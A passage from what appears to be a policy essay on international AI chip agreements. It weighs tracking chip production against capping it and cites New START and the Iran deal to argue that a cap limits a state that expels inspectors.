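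That is a good argument for counting chips as they leave the factory, but not for limiting their number. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track production, four of them without a cap. If the inspectorate knows where every new chip goes and can see what it does, the total may not matter much.

A production cap would matter if the agreement broke down, because a state that expels the inspectors ends the checks on use and can then use all its chips for any purpose. This is why Scher and colleagues include an optional limit on production even though they prefer to regulate use. Under a cap, a state that withdrew would start with less computing power and need time to make more chips. This matters more if the parties think withdrawal is likely. New START and the Iran deal both lost their inspections years before their limits were due to expire.
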